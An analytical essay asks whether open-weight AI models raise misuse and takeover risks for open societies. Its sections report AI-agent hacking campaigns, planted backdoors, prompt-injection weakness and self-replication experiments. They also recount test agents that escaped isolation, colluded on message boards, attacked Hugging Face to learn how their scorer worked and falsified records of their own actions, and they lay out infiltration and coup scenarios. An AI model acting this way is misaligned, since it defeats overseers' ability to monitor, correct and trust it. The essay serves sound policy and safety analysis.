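A group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda and links to the Chinese state ran the campaign that began nine days after ARTEX closed. Between 17 and 28 October, it targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including the office of a European prime minister and 19 American organisations in fields such as defence and nuclear energy. Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, reports that the AI agents sometimes issued more than 1,500 commands an hour, whereas human attackers typically issue up to 40.

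The number of victims depends on the standard of proof. Kapko's figure of about 140 compromised organisations includes cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) counts nine in which the firm confirmed that the intruders did something after getting in. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and no government or victim had confirmed its findings by early November, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026).

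Vapor Panda also used DeepSeek, and it is again unclear whether it ran a private copy. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) mentions DeepSeek and "another commercial LLM". That wording fits a paid service slightly better than a downloaded model.

An earlier campaign combined a Chinese model with an American tool. *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign* (Paganini, 2026) reports that in June 2026 researchers at the security firm Hunt.io came across 13 servers in Hong Kong, one of which the attackers had left open with 2,431 files on it. The attackers had used DeepSeek's V4-Pro for reasoning and Anthropic's Claude Code, a program that lets a model operate a computer, to carry out the work. The security company Deepwatch lists victims in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan, and says the group was also scouting US government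 bodies.

The best-documented case of hackers running models privately comes from North Korea. The South Korean security firm Genians spent months studying servers used by Kimsuky, a group under North Korea's main intelligence agency. It reported in August that it had found traces of three programs for running language models on the user's own computer. Kimsuky had connected at least one of these programs to a collection of documents so that it could ask the model about their contents. Genians points out that a private model sends no conversations to an outside company, which would appeal to a state's hackers.

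Genians found many Korean-language tutorials but no sign that Kimsuky had trained or fine-tuned a model, and judged that the group was still learning. Kimsuky had also used generative AI to write bait documents about investments and digital currency. Genians did not establish that the private models wrote them, so the clearest case of private use is not tied to any particular victim.

| Case | Origin of the models | Who ran them | Attacker | Victims or targets |
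|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG, 2025 | China | An American hosting company | Probably Russia | Ukraine |
| Hong Kong servers, June 2026 | China; American tool | Unclear | Probably China | Thailand, Taiwan, Afghanistan |
| Kimsuky, August 2026 | Language models unnamed | The attackers | North Korea | None tied to the private models |
| South Korean banks, autumn 2026 | China and the United States | Probably a reseller, for DeepSeek | Probably China | South Korea |
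| Vapor Panda, October 2026 | China, at least in part | Unclear | China | At least 14 countries |

Most of the identified victims are in open states, and all the attackers probably worked from closed ones. This gives the fourth premise some support, though not for the reason given there. South Korea was harmed because someone abroad wanted South Korean customers' data, not because it couldn't stop its own people from downloading models. A closed state that protects or tolerates hackers who attack foreigners can therefore shift harm onto open states, with or without open-weight models.

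The victims were not all in open states, however, because spies choose targets for the secrets they hold. The Taliban run Afghanistan without elections. Vapor Panda also broke into the interior ministry of a Middle Eastern country, and few countries in that region count as open. The list is also biased, because the firms that compiled it are American or South Korean and rarely publish reports on hackers who work for their own governments.

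Documented cases also tend to miss private use. Investigators learned of the Hong Kong, South Korean and Vapor Panda operations largely because the attackers left files exposed on their own servers. A careful attacker with a private copy would leave much less evidence, so the small number of documented cases doesn't rule out a good deal of unnoticed use.

Attackers also use closed models. Cyber Security News' *Hackers Use Claude and GPT-Powered Tools* (2026) describes two groups that used commercial models to break into government, transport and financial networks in Latin America. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. Anthropic had noticed the activity, closed the accounts and warned the targets, which nobody could have done if the hackers had been running their own copy of an open-weight model. But AISI estimates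 that hackers who lose access to a closed model would have to wait only a few months for an open-weight model of similar ability.

### Malware and disease that spread by themselves

All these attackers chose their victims, but someone who releases a self-spreading program gives up much of that choice. The WannaCry malware of May 2017, which the United States and Britain blamed on North Korea, reached about 150 countries. It disrupted British hospitals, payments at PetroChina's petrol stations and about a thousand computers at Russia's interior ministry. A month later Russian military hackers released NotPetya against Ukraine, and it also damaged the Danish shipping company Maersk and the Russian oil company Rosneft. Neither attack involved AI, but a similar program made with an open-weight model would also spread to whichever computers had the flaw it exploited, under any kind of government.

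A contagious disease would also cross borders, although governments can slow it. Suppose an outbreak doubles every four days and a closed state keeps out 99 per cent of infected travellers. The outbreak inside then starts with a hundredth of the cases, which delays it by

log₂(100) × 4 days ≈ 6.6 × 4 ≈ 27 days.

A four-week delay is useful if the government spends it preparing. To make a lasting difference, the government would also have to slow the spread inside the country. China did both for almost three years during the Covid pandemic, but so did New Zealand and Taiwan, which are democracies. A closed political system can impose a lockdown with fewer objections, but it does not make people immune. When China dropped its restrictions in December 2022, the virus infected most of its population within weeks.

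Nobody has publicly documented a biological attack made with an open-weight model, so the evidence on this risk comes from experiments. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes the most direct one, a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks resembling those involved in making a virus. Some could use leading AI models and others only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of the internet-only group. These percentages represent roughly four and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 means that AI reduced the chance of success.

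The trial is somewhat reassuring about the models of that time. It is much weaker evidence about current ones, because open-weight models are now more capable in general than those in the trial.

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it deliberately trained a version to be as capable as possible in dangerous biology. That version still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, and at most slightly better than the open-weight models already available. OpenAI wanted to publish the model, but the test was sensible because it examined what an attacker could make of the weights, not only what the model did on release.

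There are also open-weight models trained on DNA instead of human language. When the Arc Institute, an American research organisation, trained its Evo 2 model, it left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Other researchers later restored some of the missing ability through further training, though the result was weak.

None of these experiments shows that an open-weight model would let a novice cause an epidemic. But even a small probability matters to every government, because the harm would be so large and so widely shared. The claim that open political systems are uniquely exposed is hardest to defend for this kind of harm.

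### Armies and police as users

Governments also use published weights, including those from rival countries. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers at Chinese institutions, among them the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military assistant called ChatBIT on an early version of Meta's Llama. They had trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue and intended it to gather intelligence and support operational decisions. Meta's licence forbade military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce that against the Chinese army.

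ChatBIT probably did not add much to China's military power. It used an old model with 13 billion parameters, and Meta said the role of one outdated model was irrelevant when China was already spending heavily on AI. Within days of the report, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. It later extended this permission to several European and Asian allies, so their security agencies could also run a foreign country's weights.

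Similarly, the Kimsuky files include Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI published, and a tutorial on turning recordings into text. Genians warns that such a tool could help the group search stolen recordings of calls and meetings. North Korea seems to have let its hackers collect American model weights.

Police can use the same models to watch people. In February 2025 OpenAI closed the accounts of users who were working on a surveillance tool. The users said the tool reported on protests in Western countries to the Chinese authorities. It appeared to run on Llama, which nobody could take away from them even after OpenAI cut off their access to ChatGPT.

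Published weights might do more of this kind of harm inside closed states. Reuters also found a Chinese paper about using Llama to process police data. China now has better models of its own, but a poorer dictatorship without AI developers could download a published model and use it to read its citizens' messages. Police reports would not list this as a crime, because the police would be doing it. Counting only harm by private criminals therefore makes closed societies look safer than they are. An open state's police could also misuse a model, though courts and journalists would have a better chance of stopping them.

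### Dependence and hidden behaviour

A published model could also harm the people who adopt it in good faith. According to Smalley, the House committees found that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The committees fear that American companies will come to depend on these models and that the models will behave in ways their users don't expect.

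The committees' case on dependence rests partly on Chinese sources. Researchers at a Chinese state academy described a strategy that combines "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The committees add that Chinese developers are taking heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidised computing. This is fair evidence of an intention to create dependence. On the depth of this dependence, the committees write that replacing a model can take months of work, whereas replacing Huawei's equipment took years.

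On hidden behaviour, the committees conclude that Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. They also drew on a joint advisory of September 2026 from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian networks. The three agencies presumably did not think the matter trivial, but an official warning is a different kind of evidence from a demonstrated defect. A few defects have been demonstrated.

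CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, reported in September 2025 that agents built on a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they process. Any attacker can exploit this weakness, whether or not the developer intended it.

CrowdStrike tested the published weights of DeepSeek's R1 and found in November 2025 that the model wrote code with serious security flaws 19 per cent of the time when a request contained no politically sensitive words. The rate rose to 27 per cent when a request to write code for an industrial control system mentioned that it was for use in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the behaviour might be a side effect of training the model to follow political rules, and did not conclude that DeepSeek had planted it.

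Researchers have also shown that a developer could deliberately plant hidden behaviour that later training might not remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Because the researchers planted it themselves, the experiment is not evidence that Alibaba or DeepSeek has done the same.

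Whether such defects would mainly hurt open societies depends on who adopts the models. An accidental flaw would also affect the Chinese local governments that use DeepSeek's models, and they probably write about sensitive topics such as Tibet more often than a foreign company like Airbnb does. A planted trigger could target foreigners, but anyone who discovered it could use it against Chinese users of the same model.

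### What defenders gain

The public knows about R1's odd behaviour because CrowdStrike could test the weights directly. With a closed model, a researcher sees only what the developer's server returns, and the developer can change the model or close the researcher's account. Published weights let many people look for hidden triggers, including people the developer would rather keep out, though they may still miss one.

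Private hosting is a second benefit. South Korean banks must keep their internal networks separate from the outside, which makes it hard for them to use AI services on other companies' servers, but they could run an open-weight model inside their own networks. Regulators had been discussing looser rules since June, and after the breaches the head of the Financial Services Commission said banks would have to use AI to defend against AI. The Korea Times' *Banks scramble to respond to autonomous AI hacking threats* (2026) reported in July that financial companies were already developing AI-powered defences, but the attacker still got in two months later.

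Open-weight models also make it cheaper to look for flaws, so the low prices that AISI calculated for them help defenders as much as attackers. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 in controlled environments to find vulnerabilities. Z.ai then released the weights under the permissive MIT licence, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes. A small software company can now search its own code for flaws with a model that costs little to run.

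The benefit may be greatest in countries that American laboratories don't serve. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A hospital in one of these countries may have no strong model except a published one. So closed societies share in the defensive gains from open weights, and some may depend on published models more than open societies do.

But an organisation that finds a flaw still has to fix it. The head of South Korea's Financial Services Commission admitted that the response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas". A better model would not have fixed weak access controls that nobody had made time to correct. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, urged organisations to act because AI was speeding up attacks. Uren (2026),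 in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, infers that the agencies no longer think such abilities can be limited to well-meaning users.

### Do closed states defend better or disclose less?

South Koreans quickly learned a great deal about their banks' security failures after the breaches came to light on 30 September. By 6 October the president had spoken about them and the regulator had warned customers to watch for phishing and loan scams. Two days later, a parliamentary committee decided to summon the heads of the five largest commercial banks. Such publicity embarrasses a government, but it lets victims protect themselves and gives banks a reason to spend more on security.

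A closed state can also respond quickly, by making organisations report incidents to officials. Since November 2025, Chinese rules have required network operators to report serious incidents within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure to do so within one hour. Officials can then order other organisations to fix the same flaw without waiting for a public debate. This could be an advantage, but outsiders can't tell how well it works because the public often never learns of the incident. In 2022, someone offered to sell what appeared to be Shanghai police records on about a billion people. The authorities did not publicly confirm the leak, and censors blocked discussion of it on the social network Weibo.

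Covid deaths in China are a rare case where an official count can be compared with an independent estimate. After dropping its restrictions, China reported about 60,000 deaths in hospitals over five weeks. *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (Xiao et al., 2023) estimated 1.87 million excess deaths over two months. The estimate covers a longer period and includes deaths outside hospitals, but these differences explain only part of the thirtyfold gap.

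Closed states also suffer attacks too visible to hide. In July 2025 hackers who support Ukraine forced the Russian airline Aeroflot to cancel dozens of flights. The month before, a group hostile to Iran's government took about $90 million from Nobitex, the country's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Both cases show that broad police powers do not make computers secure, though neither is known to have involved an open-weight model.

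Open states could appear to suffer more harm solely because more of their incidents become public. Suppose attackers using open-weight models cause 100 serious incidents in open states and 100 in closed ones. If the public learns of 60 in the open states and 10 in the closed ones, open states will seem to suffer six times as much. Nobody can correct the count because the rates of disclosure are unknown. The known cases support the claim that open societies are exposed to attacks with AI, and some of those attacks used models whose weights are public. They do not establish that the harm falls mainly on open societies, or that most of it depended on downloaded weights.

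## Do open weights make a misaligned AI takeover likelier in open societies than in closed ones?

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues a goal its operator did not intend, and people can no longer correct it or switch it off. A misaligned AI takeover is the extreme case. The criminals and spies who have attacked banks and governments with AI models, by contrast, wanted the harm they caused.

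Misuse can turn into loss of control. Someone who releases a self-spreading AI program to steal money may be unable to stop it once he has the money. Bengio and colleagues therefore include deliberate instruction among the ways an AI system could undermine human control, though they call misalignment the more common concern. In either case, they think the system needs sufficient ability, a tendency to use that ability against human control, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. The opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can access, and what its operator authorises it to do.

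Publishing a model's weights lets anyone retrain it to behave differently and decide where it runs and what it may do there. This affects two of the three conditions for a takeover, but it does not make the model more capable.

The effect of a country's political system also depends on the scale of the takeover. If AI systems took over the whole world, people in every kind of state would lose, so political systems could only affect where the takeover began. But an AI system might also capture a single government, as Harari imagines, and then how that government works could decide whether the attempt succeeded.

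### How open weights could add to the danger

Publishing a model's weights lets more people run capable agents without anyone watching. A company that serves a closed model can search the records of all its copies for signs of trouble, but it may miss some. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts before it disclosed, on 30 July 2026, three incidents in which Claude models had got into outside systems during hacking tests. In August it found a fourth incident among transcripts that the scan had missed. Somebody with a private copy usually has no monitoring team and may not keep transcripts. Agents like those in Vapor Panda's spying campaign also work too fast for a person to check each command as it appears.

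Most private operators, however, control very little. An agent that goes wrong at a small accountancy firm could ruin the firm and some of its clients without getting any closer to controlling a power grid or an army. The risk of takeover depends more on how many unsupervised agents have access to something critical, a number nobody has counted.

A developer also cannot withdraw a published model that turns out to be misaligned. The fault may stay hidden until the model meets a situation unlike its training. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. If a published model had a fault like this, existing copies would keep it, so the fault may stay in use longer than it would in a closed-weight model. But outsiders can examine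 published weights, as CrowdStrike did with DeepSeek's R1, so they may find faults sooner.

Finally, open weights could add to the danger because an agent can copy them. RepliBench, a set of tests built by Black, Stickland and colleagues, divides autonomous replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, installing them on a computer, and keeping them running there for a long time. An agent can download public weights, whereas it would have to steal a closed model's weights from a company that guards them.

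### Autonomous replication

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an AI agent deploying a complete working copy of itself, including its weights and software, on other machines without human supervision. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that models could not reliably carry out key steps, such as passing the identity checks of companies that rent out computers. Experiments published since then have tested whether agents can replicate by breaking into computers, which does not require passing an identity check.

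In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research told agents to break into a vulnerable server, install a model on it and start the model running. They ran more than 1,000 trials. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a single data-centre chip, succeeded in 16 (33 per cent) of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse. The researchers then started the same model on a computer in Canada with one instruction. It broke into a machine in the United States and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the Finnish copy did the same to one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

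The researchers also tested closed models. These run on their developers' servers and could not copy their own weights, so the researchers had them try to install the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B instead. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of the runs it did not refuse. In some runs, most often with Opus, the agent found that the weights were public and downloaded them from Hugging Face, although nobody had suggested this. A closed model could therefore spread an open one. The copies would have Qwen's abilities and training, and would take only their instructions from the closed model, so the closed model itself would not have fully escaped. But it could set many agents working outside its developer's control.

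These were easy targets. Each server had a single flaw and none of the usual defences, and stored login details where real websites rarely keep them. The agents also had their target's address in advance.

For a program like this to spread, each copy has to make more than one further copy, on average, before somebody shuts it down. In the version of the test where agents had to continue the chain by themselves, they produced a working copy in only 6 per cent of runs. At that rate, each copy would have to attack about

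1 ÷ 0.06 ≈ 17 suitable machines.

A replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so 17 attempts might take between 9 and 17 hours. That is well under the 10 days a typical company needs to detect an intruder, according to a figure Air and colleagues cite. Finding 17 machines that are badly defended, reachable over the internet and equipped with the right chips would be harder. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

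A second experiment used a network more like a real company's. For *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a self-spreading program around an open-weight model and released it on an isolated network of 33 machines with common security weaknesses. In 15 runs of seven days each, it copied itself to about 20 machines on average. Copies on machines too weak to run the model relied on the model running on other infected machines. WannaCry and similar programs exploit a fixed set of flaws, so defenders can stop them by repairing those flaws. This program worked out a separate attack for each machine, and it exploited three flaws that became public only after its model's training ended. It used no AI company's servers, so no AI company could have cut it off.

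AI models may next be able to spread across cheap household devices. Zhou and Freeman (2026) studied this possibility for products such as television boxes and smart ovens in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests, from which the researchers had removed some security measures. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer managed many of the steps but made mistakes combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Such a program might take days to double in number, but shutting down one data centre would not stop it. Zhou and Freeman work for Anthropic, which competes with the publishers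 of open-weight models, though the other two groups reached similar conclusions about what such models can do.

In all these experiments, people told the agents to spread, so the results are evidence of ability but little evidence of whether an agent would try to copy itself unprompted. Air and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute had reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations up to 2025. But an agent could start copying itself without any ambition to spread, because copies can help it complete an assigned task. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a test in which agents have to keep a service available while an automated process repeatedly shuts parts of it down, and making more copies is a natural way to do that. Air and colleagues cite an earlier study in which more than half of the models tested attempted to replicate under pressures of this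 kind.

One expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that ransomware, stolen passwords and other ordinary attacks were probably more urgent for now. That seems right. The experiments give more reason to worry about a person deliberately releasing a self-replicating agent than about one that starts spreading on its own.

They also give no reason to expect the copies to stay in open states. Palisade's chain went through four democracies because the researchers had rented machines there. Outside a laboratory, copies would go wherever they found suitable chips and poor security. China's firewall would do little to stop an agent from fetching its weights, because ModelScope hosts them inside the country.

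### Five hundred operators

A simple calculation shows why the number of operators could matter. Suppose that 500 people or organisations run capable agents unsupervised, and that each has a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophic failure in a given year. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39, or 39 per cent.

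The failures may not be independent, though. If everyone runs the same model, the same fault could appear everywhere at once, for example on a particular date. In the extreme case, all 500 agents fail together or none do, and the chance of any failure is 0.1 per cent. If the operators instead form ten groups of 50, each with its own model, and each group fails as a whole, the chance is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1 per cent.

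Correlation therefore seems to make the world much safer if one failure is enough for a takeover. But all three cases average half a failure a year, so when failures are rarer, more of them happen at once. That matters if people can contain a single rogue agent but not many.

| How the failures are related | At least 1 failure | At least 5 | At least 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 39% | 0.017% | Practically zero |
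| Ten groups of 50 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.0045% |
| All 500 together | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Independent operators would be the most dangerous arrangement in the table if a single failure could bring about a takeover, but if it took a hundred failures at once, the greatest danger would come from everyone running the same model. Open weights probably push toward both arrangements, because they allow more people to run agents, but many of those people build on the same few models. Their agents would share some faults but not others, such as faults in the permissions each operator grants.

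The calculation also gives the chance of a failure anywhere in the world, without accounting for where the 500 operators live. Suppose that 300 are in open states and 200 in closed ones. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 26 per cent in the open states and 18 per cent in the closed ones. (These add up to more than 39 because both can happen in the same year.) But if any failure would lead to a worldwide catastrophe, people in Norway and Vietnam face the same 39 per cent risk, whatever their governments allow. If the closed states stopped all 200 of their operators, the risk would fall to 26 per cent in Norway as well as in Vietnam.

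### The strongest models are closed

All this assumes that an open-weight model could take over, or at least start a takeover. The main objection is that this ability should appear first in the strongest models, which are closed and come mostly from American companies. Those companies also have far more computing power. If each of the 500 operators ran a server with eight chips, together they would have 4,000, while the largest AI companies each have hundreds of thousands. A misaligned system that gained control inside such a company would start with far more resources than agents scattered among small operators.

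The most serious loss of control on public record fits this objection. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test their hacking ability. Many received impossible tasks. The company meant to keep each agent isolated, but some, while looking for ways to cheat, found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and about 700 of them joined a several-day attack on Hugging Face.

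METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the automated scorer worked. They had already worked out how to produce the right answer to every task, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got it. They did not seem to be after money or power. They joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assignments. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined contained some falsified commands, all small in scale.

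Publishing weights played no part in the loss of control over these agents. They used OpenAI's closed models, including one the company had not released, and worked on OpenAI's own servers, where the company could monitor them and end their runs.

This was not the only such incident. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on a small German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents shared answers and ways to get around their restrictions, and were probably a different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's four incidents also involved closed models.

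This record is good evidence that loss of control can begin with closed models in an open society, but weaker evidence that open-weight models are safer. OpenAI runs enormous numbers of agents, keeps transcripts, and let METR's investigators work on its premises for six days. A private operator might not notice that an agent was misbehaving, and if something similar happened at a Chinese company, outsiders might never hear of it. METR's account is also limited, because OpenAI could remove non-public information from it and the investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents that often made mistakes.

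*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes several things that people call "rogue AI". Agents have already broken out of their test environments and broken into other people's systems. Two further steps remain hypothetical: full escape, in which an AI system runs beyond its developer's reach, and infiltration, in which it secretly works from inside the organisation that runs it. Open weights matter mainly for escape, because a published model is already beyond its developer's reach and infiltration doesn't require published weights.

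Cotra (2026), one of METR's investigators, is more worried about infiltration. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* describes how agents could set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, bring newer models into it and weaken the systems meant to catch them. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the hidden group could gain control of the development of future models. By then governments and armies might depend on those models, which would let the group seize power by force. Cotra thinks the July attack was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", measured from the simple cheating of six months earlier. This is a personal judgement, and the scale has no agreed units. She also makes a more precise forecast, that the strongest agents would probably be able to set up such a hidden operation within six months, but it covers only the beginning of her scenario.

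Independent evidence supports that beginning. Wiblin, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, reports that a tester placed inside Anthropic found weaknesses that would let models run small unauthorised operations there. The tester also found the models "comically bad" at parts of the job, such as hiding secrets from the AI systems monitoring them.

The objection does not settle what happens if the first models capable of a takeover are closed and their developers keep them under control. An open-weight model of the same ability could follow some months later, and nobody could control every copy. Open weights would then be the greater danger, unless people had used those months to strengthen their defences. If the developers fail to control the closed models, however, the takeover may be over before any open-weight model is capable of one.

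### Does wide access strengthen the checks that Harari relies on?

Harari's argument that dictatorships are easier to capture depends on a democracy's courts, legislature and press being able to keep up with a government that uses AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives a reason to doubt that they can.

Forethought points out that even dictators need soldiers to obey and officials to carry out orders, so a ruler falls if enough of them refuse. Advanced AI systems loyal to one person could replace many of those soldiers and officials. An AI's builder could also plant secret loyalties in it. And if only a president or the head of an AI company could use the best AI for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, that person might prepare a coup that nobody else could foresee or resist. These dangers depend on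 AI far more capable than the models of 2025, and Forethought argues that they threaten democracies as well as autocracies.

Forethought's remedy for exclusive access is to share advanced AI with several independent institutions. Publishing weights is the widest form of sharing. A court could use its own copy of a model to examine thousands of pages of emergency decrees, and a newspaper could use one to search leaked files. They could also buy access to a closed model, but a government might order the company that runs it to cut them off. Everyone lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the American order in June, but an institution running an open-weight model on its own computers could have kept using it. This independence is the best reason to think that open weights support Harari's checks.

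How much open weights help depends on how far ahead the government is. A newspaper with one server and a model a few months old would face a president with newer models and whole data centres. If AI improves gradually, the newspaper might still understand what the president was doing. If AI begins to improve itself very quickly, as Forethought fears, its model might be useless.

Forethought does not recommend publishing everything. It also wants developers to prevent unauthorised access to models without safeguards, and anyone can remove the safeguards from a published model. A colonel planning a coup could then use it. Giving courts, legislatures and auditors secure access to several companies' models would meet Forethought's recommendation without giving the colonel access.

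A coup could also lead to a misaligned takeover. Forethought warns that a person might seize power with AI systems that only pretend to share his aims, and that those systems might later take power from him. He would be especially vulnerable because most people around him would oppose a coup, so he could not easily ask them to oversee the AI systems he was using against them. This could happen in the United States or China, although a dictator has already removed some of the people who might object.

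### When ministries and armies run the same few models

Harari's dictator is vulnerable because every decision goes through him. He would be more vulnerable if his ministries, police and army all used the same few families of models. Many Chinese local government agencies already use DeepSeek's models, though outsiders don't know which models the central ministries and army rely on. If most of these institutions used versions of one model, they would be in the position described in the bottom row of the table, where a hidden fault is unlikely to cause trouble on any given day but could affect all of them at once. For example, the police might check a ministry's report with a model that had the same blind spot as the one that wrote it.

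Open weights contribute to this by making it cheap for many offices to adopt the same model. They may also make the fault easier to find, since foreign researchers can study the published version without the government's invitation. Those researchers cannot study a version that the army has altered and kept private.

Closed states also have some protection against a takeover. Dictators often divide their security forces into rival services so that none is strong enough to overthrow them, and they might use rival AI models for the same reason. China has enough developers to make that possible. Its leaders could also order every ministry to replace a faulty model without waiting for a legislature or a court. But they would first have to learn that the model was faulty, and officials in closed states often have good reason not to report bad news.

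The governments of open states may also come to depend on a single supplier. Forethought recommends that they buy military AI from several companies and let no one person control enough of it to stage a coup. Open states have an advantage here if they use it, because a legislature can put such rules into law and journalists can find out whether the army follows them.

The variety of models also matters outside government. Many developers already rely on Qwen as a base. If Congress, the Supreme Court and the newspapers all relied on models built from the same base, an AI that could deceive one of them might deceive the rest in the same way. Harari's many checks would then give less protection than the same number of independent checks.

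### What each side has to assume

Open weights make a takeover more likely in open societies only if a model some months behind the best could begin one, even though defenders might have stronger models, and if open states have more unsupervised agents with access to critical systems. The second condition may be true of some rich democracies, but people in China can get the same weights, and Chinese rules exempt most private use. Open societies would also suffer more from a takeover only if it stopped at some border. That is plausible if an AI system captures one government, but Harari's argument suggests that dictatorships are easier to capture.

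The opposite view also depends on assumptions. The first is that the strongest models will remain closed and well ahead, although Kimi K3.1 Pro has already come within about two months of them in general ability. The second is that either the AI companies will lose control first, or defenders will make good use of the time before open-weight models catch up. Supporters who also rely on Harari must assume that courts, legislatures and newspapers will use capable models that don't all fail in the same way. A democracy whose institutions bought all their AI from one supplier would have much less of the protection he describes.
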